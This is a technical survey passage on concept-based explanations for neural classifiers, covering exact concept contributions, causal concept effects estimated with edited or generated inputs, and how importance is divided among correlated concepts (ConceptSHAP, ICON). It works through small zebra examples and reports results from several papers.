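Parchami-Araghi and colleagues obtain concepts by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 vectors, one per concept, and rewrites the activation at each image position as a combination of a few of them, usually 16 or 32. People name the concepts only after the autoencoder has learned them, by looking at the images that activate each one most.

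The rest of the network receives only the rewritten activation, so nothing can reach the class score without passing through a concept. The contributions follow in three steps:

1. All later layers are B-cos layers, so the class score is Σₚ wₚ · Fₚ, where Fₚ is the rewritten activation at position p and wₚ the weights for this image.
2. The autoencoder has no bias, so Fₚ = Σₖ uₚₖ dₖ, where dₖ is the dictionary vector of concept k and uₚₖ its strength at position p.
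3. Substituting the second formula into the first and changing the order of the sums gives

class score = Σₖ [Σₚ uₚₖ (wₚ · dₖ)]

The expression in square brackets is the contribution of concept k, and the decomposition leaves no remainder. In a picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. This may not be the colour's whole contribution, since other concepts in the dictionary may also partly respond to it.

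The same derivation works between layers, with the strength of a later concept replacing the class score. The contributions of the earlier concepts add up to that strength. The derivation still holds with the autoencoder's ReLU, because the ReLU multiplies each number by either 1 or 0. In the school-bus example, an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the strength of a later concept for wheels.

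All classes share one set of concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When a network labelled a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores.

#### Tests and costs

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important, for eight images from each of 50 classes. The class score and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than when they ranked them with gradients or with Sobol indices, which measure how much the score varies when concepts are masked at random. The comparison with Sobol indices isn't quite fair, because the large dictionary meant they needed so much computation that the researchers used 4 sampling designs instead of the 32 in earlier work.

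In earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because of a handful of concepts that were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which would make them act much like the biases that the design removes. The concepts' contributions are exact, but they don't identify anything specific to an image. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and their ranking still did better than the other two.

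Adding autoencoders to the B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and increased the time one of them took to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts easier to interpret than the network's own feature maps, but they still gave some concepts low ratings, and a concept's exact contribution explains little if nobody can interpret the concept.

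### Exact sums and ordinary networks

Different sets of contributions can add up exactly to the same output. For the B-cos unit with inputs of 4 and 3, the unit's weights give contributions of 2.30 and 2.30, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 1.66 and 2.95. Both pairs add up to 4.61. They differ because changing the input also changes the cosine. Integrated gradients take this change into account, but the unit's weights for a single input do not.

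Neither pair matches the drop in output when an input is set to zero, which is 2.69 for the first input and 3.17 for the second. So although FaCT's contributions describe exactly how the network computed a score, a 4.3% contribution from yellow doesn't mean that the score would fall by 4.3% without it. The deletion test supports the ranking of the concepts but doesn't support the percentages.

The exact accounting doesn't carry over to standard networks, even though those with ReLU can also be rewritten as a weighted sum for each input. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies B-cos layers to graph neural networks, notes that the weights in such a sum generally lack the alignment with the input that makes B-cos weights interpretable. Biases also add points to the score that can't be assigned to any input.

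FaCT's figures also apply only to FaCT itself. They don't exactly describe even the B-cos network it was built from, because the autoencoder changes the activations slightly. FaCT does show that a network can classify ImageNet almost as well while computing its scores from a sparse set of learned concepts. But a standard classifier with similar accuracy may give yellow a very different weight in recognising a school bus.

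## Causal effect of adding or removing a concept

To find out what the score would have been without the stripes, someone has to change the picture and run the network again, because a contribution doesn't show this. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a concept's causal effect as the average difference between the network's outputs with the concept present and with it absent, while everything else in the pictures stays the same.

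### Changing a concept and observing it

In symbols, the definition is

causal concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the network's output for image I, E is the average over images, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone sets C to the given value, instead of selecting the images that already have it. Without the operator, the formula gives the conditional difference, E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which only compares images that have the concept with images that lack it.

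Goyal and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a network that recognises bicycles without relying on cars, and a dataset in which the presence of a car has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of a bicycle. Suppose that cars and bicycles each appear in half of the pictures, and the network outputs 1 for a bicycle and 0 otherwise. Then 90% of the pictures with a car also show a bicycle, as do 10% of those without one, so the conditional difference for cars is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The causal effect is 0, because editing out every car would not change the outputs.

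In the small zebra network, the conditional difference for grass is −0.67, even though changing g in any of the four images has no effect on the score. The three zebras on grass have an average score of 5.33, and the one on bare ground has a score of 6. The gap comes entirely from the faint stripes of the zebra in image D, which happens to stand on grass.

### Which change to make

The causal effect of stripes in the small network depends on what the experimenter does to them:

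| Change to the stripes | Images A, B and C | Image D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set s to 1 instead of 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Remove the stripes that are there | −4 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Add one unit | 0 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Halve the stripes | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

All four averages are causal effects of stripes on the zebra score, so saying that stripes have an effect of 4 is incomplete without specifying the change that produced it.

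Removing the stripes lowers the score by 3.5 points on average, the same as their average contribution under integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The two values match because stripes and horse shape add to the score separately. If the score were s·h instead, integrated gradients would split it equally between the two features, but removing either one would lower it to 0, so the two removal effects would add up to twice the score.

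When removing a concept from a photograph, the experimenter also has to decide what replaces it. A zebra without stripes could be white, brown or grey, and a network may respond differently to each. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect relative to a generative process, the procedure that turns a list of concepts into an image. A simple example is pasting a picture of a car onto a street scene. Measuring the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors is harder. The ideal change would replace each male doctor with a female one in the same clothes and position.

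### Bars and pasted objects

To measure true effects, Goyal and colleagues made pictures in which they could change one concept exactly. The simplest pictures showed red or green bars, and the network had to recognise their orientation. Schrouff and colleagues later used similar bars. Goyal and colleagues trained several networks on data with different proportions of red bars in the two classes, then recoloured the test bars and recorded how the output changed.

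They also pasted an object, such as a dog, from another photograph onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
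|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

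The first row shows confounding without any real effect. The network ignored colour, but the conditional difference was 0.21, almost exactly what the mix of colours alone would produce. If the classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A network that recognises orientation perfectly will therefore have a conditional difference of 0.2, whether or not it uses colour.

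The TCAV score of 0.76 may have the same cause, because the same mix in the example pictures would tilt the direction for red towards "horizontal". Another possible cause is noise in the estimated direction, which also affected the TCAV scores in Schrouff and colleagues' tests.

TCAV scores and true effects are on different scales. A neutral concept has a TCAV score of 0.5 and a causal effect of 0, so a score of 0.76 is only 0.26 above neutral. Subtracting 0.5 doesn't make the two comparable, because the score is a fraction of images and the effect is a change in probability. A small positive effect on 72% of the images would produce both the score of 0.72 for pasted objects and the effect of 0.13, yet Goyal and colleagues treat the score as far too high. They also report a TCAV score of zero for colour when both classes had equally many red bars, and interpret it as no importance, although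 the neutral score is 0.5.

TCAV ranked the four pasted-object networks correctly. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the effect rose with the correlation in the data, and the conditional difference gives the same order. A further experiment, with bars, separated the effect from the correlation. In the data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, but with enough training data the network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was 0. The TCAV score was 1.0.

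### Estimating the effect with generated images

For most photographs, nobody can change a single concept exactly. Goyal and colleagues approximate the change with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder builds an image from a code and two labels, one for the class and one for the concept. They use it in two ways:

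- Dec-CaCE draws a random code and decodes it twice, with the concept label on and off. The estimate is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for the two generated images.
- EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, flips the concept label and decodes the result. The estimate is the difference between the outputs for the real image and the generated one. It can be computed for any chosen set of images, such as the ones that the classifier got wrong.

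Dec-CaCE came close to the true effects. For bars, it gave 0.02 where the true effect was 0.00 and 0.59 where it was 0.58. For pasted objects, its largest error was 0.06. EncDec-CaCE was often far too low, giving 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58 and 0.04 where it was 0.39. One possible reason is that the code already contains the bar's colour, so flipping the label changes little. EncDec-CaCE also compares a real picture with a generated one, so its estimate can include the effect of lost image quality.

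On coloured handwritten digits, the true effect of colour ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. Both estimators were within 0.005 of the true effect, while the conditional difference was between 0.118 and 0.154.

Goyal and colleagues then studied a network that classified portraits of celebrities as male or female. They wanted to measure how blonde hair affected the classification. The true effect was not available, so they used StarGAN, a generative model known for changing hair colour realistically, as a reference.

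| Blonde women and men in training | StarGAN | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Both estimates are much closer to the reference than the conditional difference is. But the reference is also an estimate from generated images, and Goyal and colleagues computed it with the EncDec formula. This may be why EncDec-CaCE matched the reference better than Dec-CaCE did, whereas Dec-CaCE was the better match for bars and pasted objects.

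A VAE learns from data in which concepts occur together, so it might add a car when asked to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic checks, which they ran on the digits:

1. Treat the class itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect. The result was 0.152, where the maximum is 0.2, because a complete switch changes the probabilities of two of the ten classes by 1 each.
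2. Add a meaningless mark to a random half of the images. Its effect should be zero, and the result was 0.003.

They say that failing either check suggests a bad estimate, but an estimate can pass both and still be bad. Neither check would catch a VAE that changes a correlated concept along with the intended one, because the random mark isn't correlated with anything, and extra changes would only make the class check easier to pass.

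### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A concept is necessary for a prediction if removing it makes the network predict something else, and sufficient if the network makes the prediction from that concept alone. An average effect doesn't show whether stripes are necessary or sufficient for a network to recognise a zebra.

Suppose the small network predicts "zebra" whenever the score is above 3. Without stripes, image A scores 2, so stripes are necessary. Stripes alone give 4, so they are also sufficient. Horse shape is neither, since image A scores 4 without it and horse shape alone gives 2. In image D, stripes and horse shape supply two points each, so both are necessary but neither is sufficient. Whether a concept is necessary or sufficient can therefore differ between two images of the same class.

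#### Deleting and scattering patches

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) tested both properties with concepts found by an algorithm, ACE. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into patches at three levels of detail and clusters the patches by their activations in a late layer. It then removes outliers, treats each remaining cluster as a concept, and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. Nobody has to supply example pictures of a concept, but a cluster may mix several things or duplicate another cluster. For instance, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

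*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3, then added or deleted each concept's patches in 1,000 other images, starting with the most important concept. Adding the top five concepts restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Deleting them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

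This supports the ranking as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about single concepts. If either of two concepts is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, although deleting both ruins it. The effect also depends on how much of the image is deleted. Ghorbani and colleagues also deleted concepts in random order for comparison, but they don't report matching the deleted areas, so the top five concepts may have had a larger effect because they covered more of the object.

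One experiment tested whether the parts need to be in the right arrangement. Patches of a class's four most important concepts were scattered over a blank image, with 100 such images per class. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of the images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

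Inception V3 can therefore recognise a zebra from loose pieces of its coat, without an outline. The result doesn't isolate the effect of stripes, because the pieces also contain the coat's other features. A blank background also contains no evidence for any other class, so the same pieces might not be enough on a picture of a sofa.

#### Looking for counterexamples

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, measure necessity and sufficiency without editing any pictures. They copy the part of the network after a chosen layer and retrain the copy to recognise the concept from that layer's activations. They then run the original and the copy on a set of unlabelled pictures and look for counterexamples to four claims:

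| Relation | Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The class requires the concept | Class without concept |
| Sufficient | The concept implies the class | Concept without class |
| Negative necessary | The class requires the concept's absence | Class and concept together |
| Negative sufficient | The concept's absence implies the class | Neither class nor concept |

The outputs are probabilities, so what counts as a counterexample depends on a threshold t. For necessity, it is a picture with a class probability above t and a concept probability below 1 − t. At each threshold, they compute

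P = share of pictures with class probability above t whose concept probability is above 1 − t

R = share of pictures with concept probability below 1 − t whose class probability is below t

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the average of F1 over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. With no counterexamples, F1 is 1. If the two probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, P and R both equal t. F1 then equals t as well, so the score is 0.5, the neutral value.

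The scores were tested on networks trained on data with deliberate clues. In one dataset, a caption always named the animal in the picture, and the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as necessary for the class "dog". In another, each digit had its own pair of colours. The colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for class 1 and 0.93 as negative necessary for class 0.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also examined how the caption "cat" affects the class dog. The sensitivities that TCAV uses were positive for every picture, as if the caption made the class dog more likely. Their own score for negative necessity was 0.96, which fits the training data, where no dog had that caption.

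They call these relations causal, but the scores only measure how the outputs of two networks are correlated. If every zebra in the set stood on grass, grass would look necessary even for a network that ignores it. The test with the "cat" caption avoided this problem because the pictures included dogs and cats with both captions, so the experimenters had in effect already intervened on the caption. Ordinary photographs provide no such protection against confounding.

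### Whether the network reacts to the concept or to the edit

An image with patches cut out looks like nothing in the training data, so the network may be responding to the holes. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to deal with this. ROAR retrains the network on the edited images to make them familiar, but the retrained network may rely on different cues. The ROAD paper showed that the shape of a hole can itself reveal the class, and its method fills the hole with estimated values instead of retraining.

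More recent work fills the gap with generated content. *OCCAM* (2026) removes an object from a photograph by inpainting, which replaces it with plausible surroundings, and measures how far the class score falls. To check for visible damage, it compares the original and edited images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ. *OCCAM* concludes that removing the object causes the fall in score. This is too confident, because the distance compares the overall statistics of the two sets, and a classifier could still react to a faint trace of the edit in individual images.

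A more direct check is to make a second edit that is just as large but leaves the concept unchanged. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev did this for six systems that detect unusual events, such as crimes, in surveillance video. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and trained a generator to rebuild the detector's input from this graph. They then compared the detector's scores for the input rebuilt from the complete graph and from a graph with parts missing. The generator produced both versions, so any general loss of quality affected both.

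Removing the outcomes and the events leading to them changed all six detectors' scores far more than removing the same number of random items, although both edits altered the input by about the same amount. This difference depended on training the model that summarises the graph to give clearly different summaries with and without the outcomes. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the two kinds of removal had indistinguishable effects. When they also trained the generator to exaggerate differences, the scores followed the size of the change in the input rather than its content. They therefore interpret their figures as measuring dependence on what the graph encodes, not the effect of cleanly removing a concept.

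Edited images can also test whether contributions predict causal effects. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from images and found a rank correlation of 0.656 between the change in Visual-TCAV importance and the fall in class probability. Concepts with a larger change in importance tended to have a larger effect, but there were enough exceptions that either measure is a poor substitute for the other.

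In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) generate image edits to find the smallest realistic change that flips a prediction, using a layer of named concepts to guide the search. This method can show what change would make the network classify a particular zebra as a horse, but not how much stripes matter on average.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

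Text is easier to edit naturally than photographs, because people can rewrite it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid online workers to change one aspect of each at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might make a rude waiter friendly, or leave the waiter out, while keeping the rest of the review. The resulting collection had 15,089 texts. Five other workers judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the aspect edits, the majority judgement matched the intended change.

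Pairs of texts that differ in only one aspect give the causal effect of that aspect on a model's output, and also its effect on human ratings. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict the stars. Changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects:

| Aspect | Human rating (stars) | BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
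| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They consider the two well aligned, and the order is the same. But service affected BERT's ratings about 45% more than it affected the human raters'. Without the edited reviews, it would be hard to separate this excess effect from the tendency of restaurants with good service to have good food too.

CEBaB is mainly meant to test explanation methods by comparing their estimates with the measured effect for each pair. Most methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of changing a review to say the food is bad, the baseline finds another review with the same combination of aspects as the edited one, then compares the model's output for that review with its output for the original.

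The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because the baseline uses the aspect's new value and predictions of the other aspects, while TCAV uses neither. Abraham and colleagues also had to replace TCAV's usual count of signs with the raw sensitivities, whose size need not match a change in probability. But one of their measures depends only on the direction of the effect, and TCAV didn't perform as well as the baseline on that measure either.

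### Concepts that cannot change alone

The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that someone can change one concept without changing any others. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for concepts that exclude each other, since a bar can't become green and stay red. For such concepts, they define the effect for a pair of values, such as green instead of red.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. It edits the concepts that an explanation cites, then asks the question again. Because removing an object also removes its properties, it plans the edits as a chain. If the first edit removes a dog, a later one can't change the colour of its collar. Four models averaged between 0.44 and 0.51 on the stricter of two scores for how well the explanations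 held up, where higher is better.

Some concepts influence others. In a job application, for example, gender might affect a person's education and work experience. An experimenter can measure gender's direct effect on the model by changing only the gender, or its total effect by also changing the education and experience to what they would have been as a result. Both are causal effects, and they can differ considerably.

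Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, measure total effects. They wrote down a causal model for each of three tasks: screening job applicants, detecting diseases from forum posts and predicting violence against nurses. The model specifies which concepts influence which others, and how strongly. To create a pair of texts, they proceed in three steps:

1. Draw values for all the concepts, and have GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write a text from these values, a text template and some facts about the writer.
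2. Change one concept and recalculate every concept that depends on it, keeping the random influences on each concept fixed.
3. Have GPT-4o write a second text from the new values, with the same template and facts and with randomness in its word choice switched off.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five language models. One of their measures is how often a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect, where guessing should give about 0.5. The best method, which scored 0.74, finds a similar text that already has the changed concept, using a language model trained on the same task to judge similarity. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored only 0.49, although they note that this had been the better approach on CEBaB. They suggest that language models edit texts much as people do, which helps when people wrote the reference edits but not when changing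 one concept should also change others.

A combination of TCAV and Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among several factors, was also inaccurate. For one disease classifier, it ranked dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness as the three most important symptoms, but sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness had the largest measured effects.

The pairs also show how sensitive the language models themselves are to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o was relatively insensitive to race, gender and age, and suggest that its developers trained it to be. Its sensitivity to gender in job applications is consistent with this, at 0.21 compared with 0.37 for gender's effect on the outcome in the causal model. But for violence against nurses, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above the 0.48 in the causal model.

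Toker and colleagues argue that their causal models don't have to match the real world, because the aim is to measure how a language model responds to the texts. This is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, since all of them are tested on the same pairs. But the size of a total effect still depends on the causal model. If the causal model didn't include an influence of gender on work experience, the same change of gender would produce a different second text, and probably a different effect on the language model.

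## Dividing importance among correlated concepts

Photographs of zebras usually contain stripes, a horse-like shape and some savanna, so each of these concepts is also evidence for the other two. A measure that scores one concept at a time may count the same evidence toward all three. It also can't show whether the list of concepts leaves out one that the network depends on.

Suppose that each concept in the small network is either fully present or absent, and that the network predicts "zebra" when the score is above 5. It then needs both stripes, worth 4 points, and horse shape, worth 2. It still ignores grass. The network classifies all of these 100 pictures correctly:

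| Pictures | Number | Stripes | Horse shape | Number on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 50 | yes | yes | 40 |
| Plain horses | 15 | no | yes | 6 |
| Striped shirts | 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| Cars | 30 | no | no | 4 |

If you knew only whether a picture had stripes, you could tell the zebras from the rest 95% of the time. Horse shape alone would give you 85% and grass alone 80%, so grass looks almost as informative as horse shape.

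Correlation between concepts also makes their directions more alike, as with red and triangles in Elements. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same for beards and neckties in celebrity portraits and adjusts the directions until they are at right angles. This doesn't determine which concept should be assigned the importance of evidence that both provide.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, score a whole list of concepts at once. They replace a layer's activation with a set of concept scores, which record how strongly each part of the picture matches each concept direction. A small extra network, g, learns to turn these scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from it. The completeness of the list, for the best possible g, is

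completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of original network − accuracy of guessing)

A list of concepts has a completeness of 1 if it is enough to match the network's original accuracy, and 0 if it is no better than guessing. In the 100 pictures, guessing is right half the time, so stripes alone have a completeness of (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9, horse shape 0.7 and grass 0.6. Stripes and horse shape together have a completeness of 1. Stripes and grass together have only 0.9, so that list is missing a concept.

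A list of concepts can be useless if it lacks just one. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs whether an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept appears independently in half of the inputs. A list missing any one of these concepts has a completeness of 0.

Integrated gradients are complete in another sense, because their contributions add up to the class score. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings and proves an upper bound on how incomplete a list of concepts can be. If a decoder rebuilds the activations from the concepts with a root-mean-square error of e, and the rest of the network magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, then the error in the predictions is at most L·e. But L may be very large in a deep network, so the bound may be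 too loose to be useful unless the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that users can also compute the completeness of concepts they labelled themselves. A high value means the concepts contain enough information to reproduce the predictions, but not that the network uses them. Yeh and colleagues pass the rebuilt activation through the original network so that the measure takes that network into account. This is a weak safeguard because g, the function that rebuilds the activation, can learn to produce a typical zebra activation whenever its input indicates grass. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the accuracy obtained from the concept depends only on how common the concept is and on the network's average prediction with and without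 it. Completeness is therefore as open to confounding as the conditional difference.

### ConceptSHAP

To divide the completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty list one at a time and noting how much each one raises the completeness. A concept's share is its average increase over every possible order:

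share of concept i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

Here η is completeness, m is the number of concepts, and S runs over all the lists that don't contain concept i.

With only stripes and horse shape, there are two orders. Stripes add 0.9 if they come first and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.6. Horse shape adds 0.7 or 0.1, so its share is 0.4. The shares add up to 1, whereas the two separate scores added up to 1.6.

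The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total completeness.
- Interchangeable concepts get equal shares.
- A concept that never raises the completeness of any list gets nothing.
- If the completeness is a weighted sum of several scores, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those scores.

The third condition doesn't exclude every unused concept. The network ignores grass, but adding it to the list changes the shares to 0.5 for stripes, 0.3 for horse shape and 0.2 for grass. Grass gets 0.2 because it adds 0.6 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing once either of the others is on the list.

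In a network that recognised 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues found a concept for grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. They explain that these animals all appear in prairie, which would make the concept's score high even if the network did not use grass to recognise them.

They also tested their method for discovering concepts, which searches for a list with high completeness, on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes. Five of the shapes determined the labels. Volunteers who looked at examples of the discovered concepts identified all five. With the other methods, volunteers identified an average of 2.75 to 3.88. But each shape appeared independently of the rest, so the experiment didn't test correlated concepts.

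A third experiment used a network that rated film reviews as positive or negative. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. To test their effect, Yeh and colleagues appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review and recorded how much the average prediction changed from its original value of 0.516.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct criticism | 0.280 | −0.413 |
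| 2. Milder negative wording | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3. Discussion of the plot | 0.174 | +0.078 |
| 4. Strong praise | 0.141 | +0.162 |

Milder negative wording has a larger share than direct criticism but only a little more than a third of its effect. The positive concepts also rank in opposite orders by share and by effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that milder wording catches weakly negative reviews that direct criticism misses. That would justify its larger share, because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to reproduce the predictions, not how far it moves them. The shares add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because of the approximation used to compute them.

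### Who gets the shared evidence

Statisticians have long faced the same problem in linear regression, where R² measures the share of an outcome's variance that a set of predictors accounts for. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes how the Shapley value divides R² among the predictors. With two predictors, each gets half of the part they share, according to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021).

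Other rules divide importance differently. Suppose that stripes (s) and horse shape (h) each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.6, and that a layer outputs a single number. Each cell below gives the share for stripes, then the share for horse shape.

| Rule | Who gets the shared part | Layer outputs s | Layer outputs 1.1s + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each concept alone | Both, in full | 1.00 and 0.36 | 0.82 and 0.78 |
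| Partial R² | Neither | 0.64 and 0 | 0.22 and 0.18 |
| Shapley | Half each | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Strongest concept first | The stronger one | 1.00 and 0 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

If the layer ignores horse shape, the strongest-first rule is correct to give the shared part to the strongest concept, while the Shapley value wrongly assigns horse shape 18% of the variance. If the layer uses both concepts almost equally, the Shapley value is about right, and the strongest-first rule gives one concept more than four times the share of the other even though their weights differ by only 10%. An analyst who has only the correlations and the R² must assume something about the layer to choose the right rule.

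In an extreme example from *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026), an input with a coefficient of 0.001 had a Shapley share of 0.2028, compared with 0.0000005 under a rival rule. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows that even a predictor with a coefficient of zero can get nearly as large a share as the one it correlates with, and calls this a fundamental problem. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) is more favourable to the Shapley division because the division allows for any causal relationship among the predictors, including one where a predictor has no coefficient of its own because it acts entirely through another. This argument matters less when auditing a network, because one concept in a photograph, such as grass, doesn't cause another, such as stripes.

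### ICON

Rane and colleagues chose the strongest-first rule for ICON because they want to screen networks for shortcuts, such as an artefact that happens to accompany a disease, without raising many false alarms. ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations, instead of the accuracy of the predictions. It needs an audit dataset, a set of labelled examples that the network wasn't trained on, and has five steps:

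1. Rescale every concept, the outcome (such as the diagnosis) and every activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome and a weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance. Subtract what each sum explains on its own side, then repeat until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The components found this way are uncorrelated, so their variances add up.
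3. For each component, calculate how much of the layer's variance the concepts and outcome explain.
4. Rank the concepts and outcome by their squared weights in the component. Add them to a regression in that order, and credit each one only with the variance that the earlier ones haven't explained.
5. Add up each concept's credit across the components. The variance left over is the unexplained share.

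The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained part always add up to 1. In the example with a single output number, ICON gives exactly the figures in the last row of the table.

Like low completeness, a large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks a concept. It may also mean that the layer encodes a listed concept non-linearly. For example, if a layer encodes only whether exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time, neither concept explains any variance by itself in a linear regression. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON can't distinguish a missing concept from a non-linearly encoded one. In the skin-cancer networks they audited, about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer was unexplained. This doesn't necessarily mean that the networks use a hidden shortcut, because a hidden layer also encodes many details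 that never affect the prediction.

### A simulation with known answers

All the evidence for ICON comes from one preprint by its developers. In their first test, Rane and colleagues generated small pictures of coloured shapes from a causal model with 100 concepts. Thirteen concepts affected only the picture, and two affected both the picture and the outcome, which made them possible shortcuts. The other 85 did not affect the picture, so their true importance was zero, although many correlated with concepts that did affect it.

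The experiment used 90 trained networks, and each concept's true share of a layer's variance was calculated by intervening on the causal model. Each method then estimated these shares from 500 pictures and 30 concepts. A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.34 means the method gave 34% of the importance to the wrong concepts.

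| Layer | ICON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON's main advantage was that correlation barely inflated the importance it assigned to unused concepts. As the correlation between unused and used concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, this importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 for ICON. With about 5,000 pictures instead of 500, partial R² was as accurate as ICON in the layer before the output. Much of ICON's benefit therefore applies to small audit datasets, which are common in medicine because labelling concepts is expensive.

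The simulation favours the strongest-first rule. The 15 concepts that affected the pictures were independent of one another, and every concept that correlated with them had a true importance of zero, so giving the shared variance to the stronger concept was nearly always right. The exception was the outcome, which stood in for a genuine disease signal and correlated with the two possible shortcuts. The simulation had no pair of correlated concepts that both mattered, such as stripes and horse shape in the last column of the table of rules.

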